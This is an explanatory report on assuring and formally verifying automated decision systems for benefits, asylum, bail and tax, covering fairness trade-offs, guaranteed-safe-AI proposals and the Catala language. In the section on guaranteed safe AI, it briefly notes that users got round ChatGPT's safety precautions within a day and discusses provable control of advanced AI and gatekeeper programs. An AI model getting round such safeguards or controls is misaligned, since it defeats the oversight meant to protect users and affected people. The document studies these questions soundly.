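# Assurance and provable safeguards for AI systems that decide about livelihoods and liberty

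## Automated decisions about people and what assurance means

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or produces output on which the decision is based. Public agencies use these systems to grant and stop benefits, process asylum claims and score people awaiting trial. Companies use them to screen job applicants, price loans and suspend workers. Such a decision is consequential when it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone's income, work, housing, credit, care, immigration status or freedom.

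Assurance means using argument and evidence to give other people justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. The term comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and was used in cyber security and quality management before AI. The developer builds the system, the deployer uses it to make decisions about people, and the affected person is the one a decision is about. The error that matters most to the affected person is a wrongful adverse decision, which is a refusal, penalty, accusation or detention that the true facts and the law do not support.

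### Three kinds of system, three degrees of human involvement

In the oldest kind of system, officials write fixed rules, programmers translate them into code, and the computer applies them to each case. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example from a US state that used software to work out who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor who visited an amputee entered that there were none. The entry was literally true and the software could process it, but the form had no place to record the missing foot, so the software could not produce a sensible answer.

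A second kind computes a score with a model trained on past cases. US courts use pretrial scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend if released. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, separate three things that people often confuse. The prediction is R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for people with recorded characteristics X. The assessment sorts people into categories, usually with a cut-off t, so that anyone with R(X) > t is labelled "high risk". The decision is what a judge or official then does. Accuracy figures usually describe the prediction, not the decision that affects the person.

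What accuracy means also depends on what the model learned from. Some models learn to predict an event, such as a missed court date, while others, such as essay-grading software, learn to copy past human judgements. For an essay-grading model, accuracy only means agreement with the earlier graders, so the model can score well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary without checking whether the essay makes sense.

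The newest kind uses a language model to read documents and write an assessment or summary. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has two such tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. One produces text on asylum policy and country conditions, and the other summarises asylum interview transcripts. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a six-month investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision, does not tell claimants, and had its experts check only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, about 22%. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these failures were serious enough to change a decision.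 Claimants are also poorly placed to find out, because they may correct the interview record but never see the summary.

Any of these systems can run with more or less human involvement. There is none when an employer's software rejects every applicant who lacks a listed qualification and nobody reads the application. With sign-off, the system proposes a result and a person approves it before it takes effect. With machine advice, a person makes the decision and considers the output along with other things. The Home Office describes its asylum tools as advice of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays its statement that trained caseworkers decide and that the tools only help them find their way around interview records and policy. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026)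 reports that US officials describe the processing of veterans' benefits in similar terms, though a member of Congress told them that some staff report incorrect output.

The boundaries are blurry in practice. Raji and colleagues cite a US state law, HB463, under which judges must either follow a risk score's recommendation or file a reason for departing from it. The judge still decides, but disagreeing with the score takes more work than agreeing. A caseworker who reads only the summary is in a similar position, since anything the summary leaves out plays no part in the decision. So a job title or a signature is weak evidence of meaningful human review, which requires someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. (The law has its own tests for when a decision counts as solely automated.)

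### What assurance is, and what it is not

The current international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A note adds that assurance is always about a claim. People can therefore assure only statements that could turn out to be false, not "the system" or "responsible AI" in general.

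ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), the edition that this one replaced, lists what an assurance claim contains: a clearly defined property, limits on its value, limits on the uncertainty, the conditions under which the claim holds and how long it holds for. In plain words, every assurance claim has the form *this system has this property, in these conditions, with this confidence*. A benefits agency might write: "We are 95% confident that, on new benefit claims in this region from January to June, version 3 of the fraud model will flag at most 5% of the people we have paid correctly."

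A claim that leaves out any part of the form can mislead, as a hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows. Its reported AUC was above 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it more than 80% of the time. Raji and colleagues report that when outside researchers checked the tool on thousands of hospitalised patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and also raised too many false alarms. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, whereas the miss rate depends on where a hospital sets the cut-off and which patients it treats. But a hospital that read "above 0.80" as "catches most cases" was making wrong assumptions about the property and conditions that the claim left out.

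Several neighbouring words often stand in for assurance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) keeps them apart:

- **Testing** determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. Running the fraud model on 10,000 settled cases and counting the wrong flags is testing.
- **Verification** confirms, with objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met. Here that means showing that the count respects the agency's written limit of 5%. (*Formal* verification is narrower: a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range.)
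- **Audit** is the process of gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far requirements, fixed in advance, have been met. An auditor might look at the test, the training data, the complaints file and the agency's conduct.
- **Certification** is a statement by an independent third party that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met.

None of these amounts to assurance by itself. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) points out that a test produces information but does not attest to anything. A certificate can be no better than the competence and impartiality of its issuer or the requirement behind it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not show that the pot is safe. Similarly, a certificate that a system approves men and women at equal rates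 does not address the risk of false accusations.

ISO/IEC defines independence more strictly than company brochures suggest. An outside consultant who audits a system for the developer and under its control is carrying out a first-party activity, as the developer's own staff would be. A deployer that checks software it is about to buy is a second party. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user.

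The UK government uses "assurance" more loosely, to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and hopes that this will help people to trust and adopt AI. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, distinguish building trust in this way from setting out a structured argument, called an assurance case, that others can inspect and contest. The difference matters for consequential decisions because good assurance work will sometimes lower confidence in a system, and that result is of little use in a process meant to promote adoption.

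### Why decisions about people are hard to assure

People often disagree about what the right decision about a person is, whereas engineers can agree on the pressure a water pipe must withstand and then test it. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. As Kaas and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly labelled black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants low risk more often. Defenders replied that a given score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true of the same scores, and more data will not settle whether fairness requires equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for each race.

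Sometimes the dispute is about the goal itself. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses a health-care model that predicted patients' costs in order to choose who would get extra care. It underestimated the benefit to black patients because less money had been spent on them than on other patients who were equally ill. The usual reading is that the developers picked a poor stand-in for medical need, but the chapter raises the possibility that the health system really did want to cut costs. In that case, predicting costs suited the deployer's goal but not the patients' needs, and no test of accuracy would have shown a fault.

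Ordinary people, too, judge fairness by more than the statistical definitions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, assigned each of 777 US adults to a scenario about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or a mortgage. Participants preferred a human decision in three of the four, and many treated privacy risks and openness to manipulation as part of a system's fairness. They were judging invented companies in an online survey, so the result is at best a rough guide to what real applicants would accept. Still, a developer who proves equal error rates probably hasn't established everything that people mean by "fair".

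Even when everyone agrees on what the right decision would be, half of the outcomes needed to check it are missing. Let Y(1) be the outcome if a court detains a defendant and Y(0) the outcome if it releases them. The court observes only the outcome that follows from its decision, so if it detains someone, it never learns whether they would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A lender likewise learns which borrowers it should have refused, because they default, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. In bail and lending, then, the errors missing from the deployer's records are the wrongful adverse decisions.

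The deployer may also have little reason to look for wrongful refusals, since the person refused bears most of the harm and the deployer may simply record a saving. Conformity assessment developed largely to inform buyers, who can take their money elsewhere, but a claimant did not buy the model and usually cannot apply to another government. Automation can also make it harder to object. A loan officer can listen to someone who explains that their credit file is wrong, whereas an online form may have no field for that explanation.

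Automation also increases the scale of errors. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets their own files wrong, but a colleague may get the same kind of case right. Software that applies the rule wrongly gets every such case wrong until somebody notices. In Britain, faulty accounting software led to the conviction of hundreds of postmasters over some twenty years. The same consistency is automation's real advantage, because it treats like cases alike no matter who opens the file. It also makes errors easier to repair, since one correction fixes all future cases, although the correction doesn't help the people already refused.

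### A worked example: the fraud flag

Suppose a benefits agency has overpaid 2% of its 100,000 claimants and buys a model to flag suspected overpayments. The model flags 80% of the overpaid claimants and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the model's performance seems respectable.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correctly paid | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
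| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

If the agency treats every flag as an accusation, it makes 1,600 right accusations and 4,900 wrong ones. The chance that an accused person was overpaid is

0.80 × 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.25,

so about a quarter of the accused were overpaid and three quarters were not. (Even the 1,600 need not be dishonest, since the agency's own mistakes can cause overpayments.) The reason is the base rate, the share of people who were overpaid to begin with. Correctly paid claimants outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the others.

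Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The model correctly classifies 94.7% of claimants, but a model that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 98%. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the model caught every overpaid claimant, only 29% of the people it flagged would have been overpaid. Reducing wrong flags would help more. For nine in ten flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.18% of correctly paid claimants, instead of 5%.

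The harm depends on what happens after the flag. If it prompts an officer to look at the file, the 4,900 people wrongly flagged may never know. If it stops payments, they lose income they were entitled to. If an officer has to sign off each flag, doing the job properly means rejecting three out of four, which is hard for someone who has been told that the model is 95% accurate.

The COMPAS dispute also arises here. Suppose the claimants fall into two groups of 50,000, with 3% overpaid in the first and 1% in the second, and the model has the same error rates for both. A flag is then right about one time in three in the first group and about one time in seven in the second. Claimants in the second group can truthfully object that flags against them are much more likely to be false, even though the agency is also truthful when it reports equal error rates.

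The 80% figure is also somewhat doubtful. To know it, the agency must have investigated a sample of people the model did not flag. If it investigates only flagged cases, it cannot count the 400 that the model missed.

Broadly, the more certain the evidence about a system like this, the less of the world it covers. A proof about rules written as code can hold for every possible claim, once someone has stated exactly what the code must do, but it cannot show that the rules are good or that the data are true. Proofs about trained models cover narrower properties over stated ranges of input. A statistical guarantee covers real cases with a known chance of error, provided that future cases resemble the sample. Outside audits can cover the data and the deployer's conduct, but their conclusions depend on what the auditor was allowed to see. Experiments on human reviewers test whether the officer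 would reject those three flags in four, though usually in conditions unlike the officer's normal work. Inquiries into failed systems cover the most, from the code to the letters that people received, but each covers only one case, after the harm has happened.

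## What a proof of safety would have to state

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "the system treats claimants fairly" is too vague. Someone must first write down what the system has to do or avoid, precisely enough for a computer to check. They must also decide whether the statement is about the program or about the people whose cases it decides. Much of the disagreement over proof is about how much of safety can be specified this way.

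### The guaranteed safe AI scheme

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general scheme for proving AI systems safe, from systems that translate code to systems more intelligent than people. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in such systems because testers may miss faults. They give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months before its release. Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

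"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the model's builders are unsure about. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, but people usually care about outcomes.

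Suppose the software at the benefits agency with the fraud model decides each month whether to keep paying each claimant. A natural specification is that nobody who is entitled to the money loses it. But the software has only a record, x, and entitlement depends on the person's real circumstances, w: what they earned, who lives with them, and how ill they are. So the world model has to define M, the set of pairs of records and circumstances that can occur together. M might include cases where an employer reports wages up to 30 days late, or where a partner who has moved out stays on the record until the claimant reports the change. If M leaves out something that does happen, such as an official merging the files of two people with the same name, the proof doesn't cover those people.

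M only lists what could happen, which helps because nobody can accurately predict what a particular claimant or employer will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours, so that the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one of them.

But an accurate M can make the specification impossible to meet. Someone who lost a job last week and someone who still has theirs may have identical records until the employer files. If only one is legally entitled to payment, any program that gives identical records the same result will get one of them wrong. The agency must then accept a weaker specification or change its procedure so that the records differ, for instance by writing to claimants before it stops their payments.

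The guarantee also weakens with time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1% a month, this lower bound falls to 0.99^12 ≈ 0.89 over a year. In an agency with 100,000 claimants, the proof might fail to cover about 11,000.

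The scheme grades each part by how much safety it would give. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data, through causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to specifications that hold in every possible world (level 5). Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through several kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read (level 10). Only verifier levels 8 to 10 count as strong. An agency that has only run its fraud model on old cases is at level 0 for the world model and level 1 or 2 for the verifier.

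### Five properties, written exactly

D(x) is what the software decides on record x. L(x) is the result the law would give if everything in the record were true, and L(w) is the result it gives for the person's actual circumstances, w. E(g) is the list of evidence the agency must hold before it can act on a ground g, such as undeclared earnings. The 28 days and the ceiling c stand for whatever limits the legislature or agency sets.

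| Property | Exact statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity with the statute | For every record x, D(x) = L(x) | The program |
| Required evidence | For every record x, if D(x) is adverse on ground g, then x contains every item in E(g) | The program |
| Ceiling on wrongful adverse decisions | In every group, the probability that D(x) is adverse, given that L(w) is "pay", is at most c | The world |
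| Individual fairness | For any two records x and x′ that agree on every relevant field, D(x) = D(x′) | The program |
| Notice before stopping | If payment stops on day t, the agency gave notice on or before day t − 28, and an officer has ruled on any reply that arrived before day t | Both |

The properties that concern only the program hold or fail regardless of what the world is like. But even a perfect proof that the program conforms to the statute would leave a gap, because L(x) and L(w) differ whenever the record is wrong. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the general distinction between a computer failing to do what its specification requires and a computer following a specification that was wrong for the world.

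The exact wording of the ceiling matters. In the earlier example, the fraud model wrongly flagged 5% of correctly paid claimants, and three quarters of its flags were wrong. If each flag stops someone's money, the model meets a 10% ceiling as worded in the table, but it would far exceed a 10% ceiling on the share of adverse decisions that are wrongful. Unlike the program properties, the ceiling also involves probabilities, which the agency has to estimate from a sample of checked cases. Dalrymple and colleagues want criteria of this kind to come, ideally, from collective deliberation, which for a public benefit presumably means that the legislature should choose c, not the software's developer.

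Individual fairness depends almost entirely on which fields count as relevant. If postcode counts, a system can treat two claimants who differ only in postcode differently and still meet the fairness requirement. Fairness between records also does not guarantee fairness between people, because two people with the same needs may have different records if one of them met a more careful assessor.

The notice property is partly about the program, because software can refuse to stop a payment until the file contains a notice dated at least 28 days earlier. It also depends on something outside the program, which is whether the letter reached the claimant in a language they read. A proof that covers only the file would still hold if every letter went to an old address.

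None of these properties is enough alone. A program that refused everybody would satisfy individual fairness, and one that paid everybody would satisfy every property in the table except conformity with the statute.

### Specifications that cannot be met together

Some conflicts are easy to spot. Suppose a statute pays a lower rate to people under 25, and the agency's list of relevant fields leaves out age. Then no program can both conform to the statute and satisfy individual fairness, and a verifier would quickly find two records that prove it.

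Conflicts between statistical properties are harder to see. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the best-known one in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and deriving it takes only a few lines. Take a group of N claimants, of whom a share p were overpaid (the base rate). The model misses a share m of the overpaid (the miss rate), so it correctly flags (1 − m)pN people. Let v be its precision, the share of flags that are right. For every right flag there are then (1 − v)/v wrong ones, which makes (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v wrong flags in all. These fall on the (1 − p)N people whom the agency paid correctly. Dividing one by the other gives the false-positive rate f, the share of correctly paid people whom the model flags:

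f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Any three of the four rates determine the fourth. So if two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 claims that officers have already picked for review. Their base rates are 50% and 30%, and both have a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
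|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly paid | 500 | 700 |
| Right flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 13% |

An innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an accusation as one in the other group, even though flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups and the model catches the same share of people who were overpaid. The same constraint applies in the COMPAS dispute. If a "high risk" label is right equally often for black and white defendants but their recorded reoffending rates differ, the groups must differ in false-positive rate, miss rate or both.

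Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, without a cut-off, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6, for example, turn out to be positive. They also required the average score of truly positive people, y, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of truly negative people, z. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so py + (1 − p)z = p. If the two groups have different base rates, the only solution is y = 1 and z = 0, which means that every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0.

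The exceptions for scores are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires coming close to one of these exceptions. The exceptions are slightly broader for flags, because a model that never flags anyone wrongly can have equal miss rates whatever the base rates are, though few agencies will have such a model.

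A common reply is that nobody needs all of these rates to be equal at once, and that an agency can choose which error it most wants to equalise. This is reasonable here because the errors affect different people. A missed overpayment costs the agency money, whereas a wrongful accusation may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. But to bring group A's false-positive rate down to group B's 13% while keeping precision at 70%, the model would have to miss 70% of the overpaid people in group A, compared with 30% in group B. If the agency does this with a different cut-off for each group, it will also violate individual fairness unless group membership counts as a relevant field.

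An agency could also make the rates equal by raising group B's to 30%, which would mean 120 more wrongful accusations and help nobody in group A. A proof of equality would go through just the same. That is a reason to specify a ceiling for each group instead of, or as well as, equality between them. (It also matters where the base rates come from. If investigators look harder at one group, they will find more overpayments there, and the recorded gap will be partly of their own making.)

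### The dispute over proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for proof in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no other method can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, but each premise of their argument matters for an agency too.

They begin from the idea that nobody needs to trust the author of a proof. Even a very capable AI system cannot prove something false, and a small, simple program can check what it has written. This is mostly right, but the checker has to work. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check line by line. The bug made a very short fake proof of the theorem appear as checked, and it affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 before it was patched. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises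 a problem that is harder to fix. Someone who receives a proof about a system on the internet cannot tell whether that is the system they are dealing with. A claimant has the same problem, since the agency may have verified one version and be running another.

Tegmark and Omohundro also hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them. Dickson denies this and points to the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software would not fail through its own bugs, but they did not prove that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis programming faults make up about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Similarly, an agency could prove its award calculator correct and still wrongly refuse someone because an employer typed the wrong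 wage.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related complaint about the guaranteed safe AI scheme in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and says he likes formal verification, but he thinks the scheme only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This answer has some force for a benefits agency, because an auditor can take a few hundred files, find out each person's real circumstances and count how many pairs fall outside M. But the confidence then comes partly from the sample, not just from the proof.

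Omohundro has replied to both critics that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are handed. He accepts that proofs about the internal weights of large language models are unlikely to be practical. Instead, he would put a small trusted program, a "gatekeeper", between the model and the world. It would let an action through only if the action came with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

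The example both sides use most is a machine that makes DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he had meant a machine that provably makes only the sequences on an approved list drawn up by a safety board. The 2023 paper did describe designs "provably safe for humans", so the stronger claim the critics objected to does appear there.

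The weaker claim is still useful, and it applies well to benefits. A fraud model or language model could propose stopping a payment, and a small verified program could block the stop unless the required evidence was on file and the notice period had run out. Nobody would need to understand the model's weights. The program would prevent the agency from acting on a score alone, though it would not ensure that the evidence was true.

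Omohundro's most general argument is that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness it has. This is persuasive for software that attackers probe, but less so for a benefits decision that is wrong because an employer misreported a wage, since no attacker is involved. For consequential decisions, the case for proof depends more on its coverage, because a proof about the program includes the rare combinations of circumstances that testers didn't think of.

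A proof of safety also assumes that someone can write the specification. Dodds, in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, distinguishes difficult tasks from those that are only expensive. Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, are only expensive to verify, because experts know exactly what a compiler should do. Nobody can state exactly what a web browser should do, so no budget would be enough to verify one. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, could not adequately specify even the PDF document format after several years of work. Every PDF reader repairs faulty files in its own way, and the team could not decide whether most of the files in a large collection were good or bad. The finished specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor any agreed idea of what they should do.

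Dodds says that good specifications tend to be mathematically clean, clearly bounded, widely agreed on and slow to change as the system evolves. Benefit rules partly fit this description. The arithmetic of an award is clean enough, but a phrase such as "living together as a couple" is not, and legislatures keep changing the rules. Law has one advantage over PDF, because a court or legislature can settle a disputed case with authority, whereas nobody can make every PDF reader handle a file the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing, so the disagreement is about how much of the work AI can take over.

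### What cheap proof changes

The effort required used to be the most practical objection to formal verification. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that it had taken people "gargantuan effort" to build and verify whole operating systems, and they expected AI to do such work quickly and at scale. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

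Events in 2026 have largely borne them out. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents with no researcher directing them produced a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers a larger job, the classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of finite symmetry). The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of checked Lean in 24 days.

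There are also results for ordinary software, which is closer to what a benefits agency runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. An agency can therefore hardly argue that proving things about its payment rules would take experts years. That objection still has force for the weights of a large neural network, which none of these projects tried to verify.

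The objection from specification is stronger, because the mathematical projects started with a specification. Martin's agents received 60 exact statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a firm that sells verification, find that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs have become easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that verification has become mainstream, but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

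Formalising a text exposes its faults. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record and many small slips, and a team that formalised a benefits statute would probably find gaps too. Mathematicians know what a repair has to achieve, because the theorem must come out true, but a gap in a benefits rule may have several workable repairs. Each would pay some people and refuse others, and a theorem prover gives no grounds for choosing one. Dodds writes that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," and for this reason expects that once proofs become easy to produce, they will complete the work on compilers and progress will then stall.

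AI can still make the choice easier to see. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and generate cases where two candidates give different results. Suppose a rule counts "income for the month" and nobody has decided whether that means income earned or received. A claimant whose employer pays early because of a bank holiday may have two paydays in one month and none in the next. If the rule counts income earned, the award stays the same. If it counts income received, the award drops and then recovers. An official shown this case can decide which result is right, which the wording of the rule alone would not allow.

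Making proofs easier to produce may also tempt agencies and vendors to prove whatever is easiest to state. Proving that a system follows rules about required evidence and logged notices is feasible and worthwhile. The limit on wrongful adverse decisions addresses claimants' fears more directly, but no amount of computing can prove from the code alone that a system stays within it.

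## Proofs about benefit and tax rules written as code

Systems that apply fixed rules are the easiest to prove correct, because the legislature has already written down much of what the program must do. A benefit statute sets amounts, thresholds and conditions, which often give a single right answer. The programs also do not need loops or recursion, which make it hard to follow every path through ordinary software (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, *CUTECat*, 2024).

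Many of these sets of rules are also short. French family benefits fit into about 1,500 lines of code, including the text of the law. Income tax takes more. In *Étude formelle de l’implémentation du code des impôts*, Merigoux, Monat and Gaie (2020) counted about 92,000 lines in the code that France's tax directorate published for 2017 incomes.

Mistakes tend to arise when a statute is translated into code. For *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko interviewed lawyers and programmers in a French administration. The lawyers write a specification in ordinary language, and the programmers turn it into code, often without going back to the statute. The specification is often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone to the lawyers. The finished code is hard to trace back to the law. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, remarks of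 one expression in the source code for income tax that only the person who wrote it could tell which article of law it represents.

### From statute to program in Catala

Catala is a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with lawyers. The programmer copies in a paragraph of law and writes the code for it directly underneath, so that a lawyer can check one against the other. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit on the sale of a main home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The section leaves some details implicit, so the programmer has to state that two years means 730 days (a regulation settles this) and that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap.

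Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Section 121 caps the exemption at $250,000 and then raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Catala handles this with default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception displaces it. Goutagny and colleagues illustrate it with an invented income tax, which looks roughly like this:

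⟨income ≤ $10,000 : 10%, children ≥ 3 : 15% | always : 20%⟩

The general rate is to the right of the bar and the exceptions are to the left. If no exception applies, the household pays 20%, and if exactly one applies, it pays that exception's rate. If both apply, as they do for a household with three children and an income of $9,000, the program stops with a conflict error. The programmer can rank the exceptions by marking one as an exception to the other, but should only if the law supports it. In an ordinary programming language, the program would probably apply whichever condition the programmer wrote first, and people might not notice that the law doesn't specify which exception takes priority.

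The Catala compiler then turns this code into an ordinary program. It gathers the scattered definitions of each quantity into one tree of exceptions, puts the calculations into a workable order, and replaces each tree with instructions that common programming languages have.

That replacement is the easiest step to get wrong, so Merigoux and colleagues proved it correct in F*, a proof language similar to Lean. They proved that if an expression e evaluates to a value v, then its translation T(e) evaluates to T(v), so the translated program gives the same answer as the original. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and took one person-month. While writing it, the team discovered that a more standard version of the theorem was false. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language, and the working compiler doesn't run the proved code. It uses a separate version of the translation, which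 the team compared side by side with the proved one. Each version is about 100 lines long.

Conformity with the statute means that the software's decision, D(x), equals the result the law requires, L(x), for every record x. In Catala, programmers write L and the compiler produces D from it. A correct compiler guarantees that D matches the L they wrote, but not that they read the statute correctly.

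### Trials and use by public bodies

Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole of French family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. Their results matched the official online simulator on the test cases they could compare. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it overlooked an exemption from the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories. The simulator's maintainers then corrected it. The discovery came from careful encoding and comparison, not from a proof. (Some later accounts place the bug in the software that pays the benefits, but the original paper places it in the simulator's code.)

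The team encoded about 15% of section 121 of the US tax code, including its core and most used exceptions, in four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers. They estimated that a small team could encode the whole tax code in a few years.

There is less evidence that lawyers can catch mistakes in Catala code. Merigoux and colleagues planted a bug that reversed a comparison in the code for part of section 121, then showed it to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of them had missed the bug. Merigoux and colleagues still found the results encouraging after so little training.

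Public bodies appear to have tried Catala but not yet relied on it. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the national family benefits fund and one with the tax directorate. OCaml's installation page for the language, *package catala*, still describes it as a research project with an unstable compiler. The tax directorate has gone further with Mlang, a separate compiler for the custom language it has used to write its income tax rules since 1990. According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, the directorate was moving its production system to Mlang.

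### Searching every income for a violation

Once the rules are code, a solver can check properties that aren't written in the statute. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula with unknowns and tries either to find values that make it true or to prove that there are none. To prove a property, someone gives the solver the opposite of that property. If the solver proves that no values make the opposite true, the property holds for every input, and any values it finds are a counterexample.

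Take an invented benefit that pays 400 a month on incomes up to 1,000. Above that, the payment falls by half of the extra income, and above 1,500 it stops. If y is a household's income, the benefit B(y) is:

- 400, if y ≤ 1,000
- 400 − (y − 1,000)/2, if 1,000 < y ≤ 1,500
- 0, if y > 1,500

The household's total income is T(y) = y + B(y). A legislature would probably want a household never to be worse off for earning more, so T(y) ≤ T(y′) whenever y < y′. The solver therefore looks for two levels of earnings, y < y′, with T(y) > T(y′).

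It can work through the bands. Within a band, total income always rises with earnings, so two incomes in the same band cannot violate the property. A household earning 1,000 or less has a total of at most 1,400, and every household in the higher bands has more than that. The remaining case is a lower income y between 1,000 and 1,500 and a higher income y′ above 1,500. In this case T(y) = 900 + y/2 and T(y′) = y′, so a violation needs 900 + y/2 > y′ > 1,500. The incomes 1,500 and 1,501 satisfy this condition.

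| Income | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 1,300 | 250 | 1,550 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 1,650 |
| 1,501 | 0 | 1,501 |
| 1,650 | 0 | 1,650 |

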